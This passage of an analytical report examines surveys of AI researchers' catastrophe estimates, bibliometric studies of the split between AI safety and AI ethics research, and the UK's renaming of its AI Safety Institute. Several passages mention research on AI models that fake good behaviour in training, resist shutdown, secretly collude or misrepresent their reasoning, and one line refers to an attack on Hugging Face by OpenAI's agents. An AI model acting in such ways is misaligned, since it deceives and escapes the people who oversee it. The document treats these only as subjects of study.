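But the category is too broad to show that experts fear autonomous weapons in particular, because it also includes malicious software and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The examples of misuse in MIT Sloan's summary of the study come from the definitions that experts read, so they don't show what experts would have mentioned unprompted. Nearly all of the selected expert comments that Saeri and colleagues published on this category are about hacking. One mentions robotics, biology and chemistry in passing, and none discusses drones that choose whom to kill.

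Experts gave this category a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or 12% if governments and companies took sensible precautions. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One participant wrote that cyberattacks already did more damage than the catastrophic threshold, so at least that person was considering financial losses as well as mass death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category covers everything from national weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. They kept it broad because experts already had to make so many ratings.

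### Whether the wording produced the worry

Thomas Dietterich, who sat on the 2009 Asilomar panel and received one of the first AI safety grants, read AI Impacts' survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, researchers had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not everyone in the field accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did answer but later regretted it, because the survey included no explanation of how AI would cause extinction. He called the focus on extinction a smokescreen for more urgent problems.

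O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They think a single number hides how unsure researchers are and how much their views differ.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, responds to this last point without claiming that the forecasts are reliable. She thinks they matter because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows this to be false. She also points out that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide how strictly to regulate a technology. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they do not justify headlines that treat 5% as a measurement.

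In reply to the charge that its questions were leading, AI Impacts says that half of the participants answered questions about everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction. It also varied the wording and got similar results, though the median estimate was 10% when the question specified that people had failed to control AI and 5% when it allowed for any cause. These estimates are inconsistent, since extinction from any cause includes extinction from loss of control, but different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

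Another survey found a far larger effect. Its researchers gave some participants examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These participants' estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts says that only one study has found this, and that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. The second point is a convincing reason to think people were not typing 5% as a shortcut for a much smaller number, but a less convincing reason to think they had worked the number out. The median answer to at least one question of this kind was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which is what we would expect if many people used 5% to mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

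Another weakness, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that its question combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some participants wrote about outcomes other than extinction, so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. The survey therefore doesn't support reports that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

The London team's question was also slanted, because asking for "one thing" makes people leave out everything else, and the word "worries" may favour dangers that feel close. O'Donovan and colleagues defend the open question because it let researchers answer in their own words instead of accepting someone else's idea of the risk, but they warn against reading too much into the results. Zhang and colleagues' question on weapons was simpler, but it did not mention any reason a country might want them, such as defence against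 an enemy that already had them.

### Who answered and who paid

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked, as one extreme case shows. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put almost the same question as AI Impacts to people at a Harvard talk on why superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer was about 50% before the talk, ten times the figure for AI researchers, and about 70% afterwards. Very few of them were academics, and they were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, but most of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such a talk.

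AI Impacts took several steps to avoid this problem, such as describing the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of people who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines more intelligent than people. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate was still 5%.

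This is strong evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the figure. It is weaker evidence that the absence of sceptics did not bias it, because those who know the subject well and refuse to take part, such as Dietterich, are missing from the results. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied. Two of them feared the consequences of such research, including that long-term risks would get attention at the expense of other problems. Some supporters of the distraction argument may therefore stay out of the survey because of it.

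The same evidence also makes the 5% less authoritative, because if people who can barely remember thinking about the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not depend much on expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. But AI Impacts found that people who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, so lack of knowledge does not seem to have inflated the figure.

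Margaret Mitchell complained that AI Impacts had left out the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. The London team drew from a wider pool that included social scientists, but it ran its survey only in English, and 77% of its participants worked in universities or research organisations. Its response rate was also the lowest of the four. AI Impacts criticises it for not reporting any attempt to reduce or measure the bias this could cause, though the London paper acknowledges that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer.

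Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with nonrespondents and found that respondents were more likely to work in universities and had been cited less. Selection is a more obvious problem in the Delphi study, because 109 of its 272 participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The team could trace the other 163 to an invitation or a colleague's recommendation. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

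Critics are also suspicious of the funders, because AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which support work on existential risk. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that AI Impacts spent much of the money it raised for the survey on paying participants $50 each, to make the sample less biased. The stronger reply is that the questions and results are public, so critics can check the survey itself for bias.

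The other teams have interests too. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, and a bank has good reason to care about cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the results. The London researchers belong to a centre for responsible innovation, and their paper recommends more work on the social risks that such a centre studies. Zhang and colleagues received money from Open Philanthropy and the Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon programme. They found that most researchers opposed work on autonomous weapons, which is probably not the result the Pentagon wanted.

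### Opinions from before 2026

All four teams collected their answers before 2026, so the researchers they questioned did not know about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents or Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Some older opinions look dated. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Kestin and Soares point out that AI has since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade before forecasters expected.

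The Delphi study, from autumn 2025, is the most recent of the four. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as "coming soon". There seems to be no published survey of AI researchers from after the summer of 2026.

A new survey might change the 5% estimate less than one would expect. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. According to AI Impacts, researchers in the second survey expected human-level AI one to five decades earlier than those in the first, depending on the question. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment stayed at 5%.

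## What researchers and a public institute choose to study

Published papers are better evidence of what researchers choose to study than surveys of their worries, because a paper takes months to write and a survey answer takes a minute. Three recent studies each sorted thousands of papers into AI safety and AI ethics. All three found a gap between the fields, but its size depended heavily on how each study separated them. Governments that fund research also have to decide which topics to include, and in February 2025 the British government changed the scope of its AI Safety Institute.

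### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

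Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to classify papers. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, one that matched only ethics keywords counted as ethics, and one that matched both counted as mixed. They tallied each author's papers by category, then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

Homophily is the tendency of people to work with others like themselves, and it can be measured here as the share of links between co-authors that stay inside a field. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo study safety and have all written papers with one another. Dev, Eva and Finn study ethics and have done the same. Cleo and Dev have written one paper together. Six of the network's seven links stay inside a field, so its homophily is 86%. Four links involve a safety researcher and three of those stay inside safety, so homophily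 for safety alone is 75%. The figure for ethics is also 75%. The overall figure is higher because the link between Cleo and Dev is one of seven links in the whole network but one of only four in each field's count. Roytburg and Miller's results have the same pattern, with 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

Cleo and Dev also connect the fields of safety and ethics. The shortest chain from Ada to Finn runs through both of them, and if Cleo left, no chain would connect the two fields.

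Now suppose that Cleo and Dev's joint paper was about ethics. Cleo has then published on both subjects and counts as mixed, and the result depends on what the analyst does with her:

| Treatment of Cleo | Links that stay inside a field | Homophily |
|---|---|---|
| She counts as a safety researcher | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| She belongs to a third group | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| She drops out of the count | 4 of 4 | 100% |

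This choice matters a great deal in the real network, where 51% of authors are mixed. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated mixed authors, but we can partly infer it from their percentages. If 100 links crossed the divide, 73.5% for safety would require about 277 links inside safety, and 68.2% for ethics would require about 214 inside ethics. Overall, 491 of 591 links would then fall inside a group, or 83.1%, exactly the published result. That match would be unlikely unless the calculation used only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller probably dropped mixed authors or assigned them to one side. If they dropped them, the calculation left out the people most likely to connect the fields, and 83.1% overstates the separation.

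The 51% figure is probably off in the other direction. The safety keywords include ordinary research words such as "testing" and "validation", and the ethics keywords include "transparency". A researcher who studies racism in hiring software and once mentions "validation" in an abstract would count as mixed. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords found most of the relevant papers, but the false match rates were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. Gemini fixed much of this by removing irrelevant papers, and it agreed with one human checker on 109 of 120 decisions and with another on 113. But the keywords still determined whether each remaining paper was classed as safety, ethics or mixed.

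The abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The table behind this claim counts authors, not papers, as its heading in the version Roytburg and Miller published in 2026 confirms. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few people with many collaborators connect this network whatever they study, so the concentration is weak evidence about the divide between the fields.

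There is better evidence of distance between safety and ethics researchers. A chain of up to five links connected only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But chains of that length connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so some of the distance between the fields exists because ethics researchers are far from everyone, including each other. With chains of up to seven links, the gap between the fields was not statistically significant.

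### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the content of 3,555 papers, because people who never write together may still read and answer each other's work. Their ethics sample was every paper from the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, since both began in 2018. Safety has no comparable conference, so they took safety papers from an earlier review, from 35 laboratories, research groups and similar sources, and from individual researchers. A paper's label therefore depended on where they found it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's paper on the dangers of an AI arms race would count as ethics because it appeared at AIES.

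OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, meaning how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. The other was for integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 3 and 4 as high, which produces four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Papers |
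|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Argues against the other field's view of the dangers | 32 |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Works within its own field | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Combines concerns from both fields but avoids their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Discusses the disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 |

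The total is 19 short because the model could not read papers whose full text was not online. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some use in every mode. Confrontation can expose unquestioned assumptions, though it can also turn into personal attacks. Disengagement lets people get on with technical work, and coexistence helps them form coalitions without settling every argument first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would like to see more bridging, at least on problems that both fields already study.

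The study's main result is that 95.4% of papers are disengaged. It defines disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a low score shows only that a paper does not discuss them. An engineer who measures gender bias in court software, for example, has little reason to discuss loss of control. The study also instructed the model to give the lowest engagement score even to safety papers that cover fairness, unless they address the ethics field's positions. It has no comparison, such as how often papers on heart disease discuss the priorities of cancer researchers, so we can't tell whether 95.4% is unusually high.

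The fields look less isolated under a looser measure, since 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field somewhere, though most of these references are brief. Ethics papers that engage with safety are more likely to be confrontational than safety papers that engage with ethics. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from the ethics sample, while 38 of the 59 bridging papers come from the safety sample. One confrontational paper, for example, argues that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. These numbers are small, and the pattern could change if the model classified a few papers differently.

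Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was initially only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever their scores differed from its scores, and changed their own if the explanations persuaded them. That raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but scores revised this way don't independently confirm the model's. The check included only 100 papers that the model had first classified as disengaged, so it could easily have overlooked bridging papers that the model missed.

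### Problems that both fields study

The same study is more useful as a map of subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up lists of the risks and remedies in each field, and one of them then sorted every paper by its title and abstract. No second person repeated the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain. The broad overlaps are easy to recognise, though:

| Shared problem | What ethics researchers tend to study | What safety researchers tend to study |
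|---|---|---|
| Systems that nobody can explain | Whether people can understand and challenge decisions about them | What happens inside a model, and how to monitor or steer it |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Whether tests capture unfair results | Whether tests capture poor performance and dangerous abilities |
| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm | How to keep systems reliable from design to use |
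| Secrecy about training data | Where the data came from, including copyrighted or abusive material | What a model memorises, and how data shapes its abilities |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether a fair system becomes unfair | Whether a reliable system starts to fail |
| Deliberate misuse | Impersonation and unethical commands | Ways to defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data |

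Some subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study racial disparities, face recognition, software that manages workers, unequal environmental damage, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. They also use methods that are rare in safety research, such as designing systems with the people those systems will affect. Safety researchers study catastrophic risk, systems that improve themselves, AI agents that secretly cooperate, and models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer.

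The fields meet most directly over the question of whose values an AI system should follow. About a third of the confrontational and bridging papers deal with moral reasoning or with ways to teach a system human preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Developers can't use some safety methods until they answer this question. To train a chatbot on people's preferences, for example, they have to decide which people to ask, and some of the confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine such varied preferences into a single target.

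About 20% of disengaged papers are about the engineering problem of making systems robust against errors and attacks, but none of the 91 confrontational and bridging papers are. The 2015 research priorities document linked present and future dangers mainly through engineering. A decade later, the papers that discuss both fields are mostly about values and governance. Robustness still matters to both fields, but the people who work on it seem to feel no need to discuss the other field.

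The gap causes practical problems because one field's safeguards can cause harms that the other field studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias them against marginalised groups. They want researchers to map such conflicts systematically and to work out together what a test of an AI system can establish. Researchers in both fields already complain that benchmarks often fail to measure what their designers intended.

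The fields may be becoming more alike. The wording of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers over the years, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools could be part of the reason, since they make everyone's prose more similar.

### Where research on racial harm ends up

Safety research could also grow without taking up the subjects that ethics researchers study. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society searched 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 for discussion of racial harm. They argue that AI cannot be safe while anti-Black racism goes unaddressed, and they suspected that the usual definition of safety leaves it out.

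They defined safety narrowly, as work that tries to understand the most capable AI systems, or to stop them from pursuing the wrong goals, escaping human control, helping people to do harm or causing a catastrophe. They classed work on the reliability of ordinary software separately. They chose this definition because AI companies use a similar one in their own safety policies. Most of these policies require action if a model could help to make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or escape control, but set no similar requirement for discrimination. The chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere are exceptions.

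A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek screened the titles and abstracts, and a second DeepSeek model examined the 8,374 papers that remained. It confirmed 6,408 of them as safety or ethics:

| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Papers in all six years | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Abstracts that mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
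| Studies of human behaviour or opinion | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Papers that name Black communities | 0 | 77 |

Only eight safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it just as a label in a dataset. But the definition makes a low number almost inevitable, because papers on social bias in language models count as ethics unless they treat bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definition partly determines where race research is placed, and say they also used measures that don't depend on whether a paper is labeled safety or ethics. But one of these measures, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on that label, because the sorting rules had already placed most papers that mention race outside safety.

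Their other two measures are stronger. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers. Only three of the 254 describe racial harm in safety vocabulary, partly because "bias" and "discrimination" are the normal names for such harm and both count as ethics vocabulary. But the pattern holds even where safety measures caused the harm. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align a model, worked worse for racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. These papers presented this as an ethics problem, although a safety measure that fails for some users could just as well count as a safety problem.

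Silva and Oduro conclude that researchers separate catastrophe from bias according to who suffers, not how severe the harm is. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were all of humanity. Their counts come from sorting abstracts, which can show where research appears but not why. The counts fit their explanation, but they also fit a more ordinary one, in which researchers divide up the work and those who study race go to conferences where others do too.

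Although fear of catastrophe is the public argument for much safety research, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about deceptive models, dangerous abilities, biological risks or ways of controlling AI that might resist. Nearly three-quarters are about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. The first figure is low partly because the papers come from selected conferences, while laboratories often publish work on dangerous abilities on their own websites. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety sample includes such material, and 33 of its papers were classed as being about models that fake good behaviour during training and 34 as being about agents that resist being shut down.

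The growth figures also bear on the distraction argument, because research on everyday harms didn't shrink as safety research grew, though it might have grown faster otherwise. Safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers in six years, while ethics kept a share of between 5% and 7% and its number of papers nearly quadrupled. Within ethics, papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 a year. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, and safety had a much larger share.

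The size of the lead depends on how "AI safety" is defined. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own collection. The two teams' labels matched for 81.1% of the ethics papers but only 27.3% of the safety papers. Silva and Oduro had put most of the other safety papers in their classes for reliability and general machine learning. The two teams are therefore largely describing different research when they report on "AI safety".

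### Military AI in the three samples

None of the studies measured research on autonomous weapons. Roytburg and Miller's keywords come closest, but they split the subject, with "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race" on the safety list and "meaningful human control" on the ethics list. A paper on whether human control could prevent an arms race might match both lists and count as mixed. The published results do not include how many papers matched these terms.

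Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of risks has categories for cyberattacks and for the design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but none for weapons that choose their own targets. Among the 163 papers outside disengagement, about five discuss geopolitical conflict over AI. Silva and Oduro have a category for surveillance and policing, with 27 papers, but no category for military use.

The three studies may include papers on autonomous weapons even though they have no category for them, since such papers could be counted under governance or human oversight. Many people who write about these weapons are lawyers, philosophers or specialists in international relations, who have little reason to publish at a machine learning conference. But anyone who used these studies to decide what to fund would find no sign of the subject.

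### The UK's institute, from Bletchley Park to Munich

A public institute's definition of safety affects its budget, its staff and the companies it tests. The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Most of the summit's discussions of risk were about advanced AI, but the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed also recognised the need to deal with bias and protect privacy.

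The institute's original remit was similarly broad, covering crime and security, the effects of AI on society, the danger that AI might become autonomous, and how well safety measures worked. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks.

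Kyle explained the name ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) wrote that it better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also had an economic reason. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying the changes would help "unleash AI and grow the economy", and that a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe.

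The announcement came days after an AI summit in Paris (ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established*, 2025). At the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned against excessive regulation of AI and against using it for censorship. The timing could suggest that Britain was following Washington, but it is weak evidence on its own.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security "from the start". If they meant that its staff had never done much on bias, little may have changed in practice. But Sunak had publicly promised that the institute would look at bias, and the government was now withdrawing that promise.

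Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now, an American research institute critical of the technology industry, objected instead to the renamed institute's plan to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. AI Now took this as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence and national security, and warned that such systems could endanger national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses. Its complaint is closer to that of the Google employees who opposed Project Maven than to Birtwistle's.

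The best case for the exclusion is that the institute should do what no other public body can. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires secret information and close cooperation with the security services, while Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection. The organisers of the Bletchley summit defended its agenda on similar grounds. However, those regulators usually act after people have complained about a system, whereas the institute can test some models before release. It could have looked for bias during the same tests at fairly little extra cost.

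The new remit covers some everyday harms as well as catastrophe. The institute gained a team for criminal misuse, which LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025) describes as a partnership with the Home Office, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse harm people in ordinary life. The government excluded harm that involves no criminal or enemy, such as an employer's software unintentionally marking women down. Loss of control also involves no human enemy, but it stayed in the remit. A written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them.

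Autonomous weapons were not among Kyle's examples. The defence laboratory was to help assess the risks of advanced AI, according to Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025). The institute's other partners include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. These bodies can help it study attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. The institute might find it awkward to ask the separate question of whether an army should let a machine choose its targets, because it works beside the Ministry of Defence.

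The institute has since worked on more than its new name suggests. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control, with support from foreign governments, charities and companies. Its researchers also helped run experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The institute thus kept studying misinformation, one of the two social harms Sunak had named in 2023, after the government had ruled out a focus on the other.
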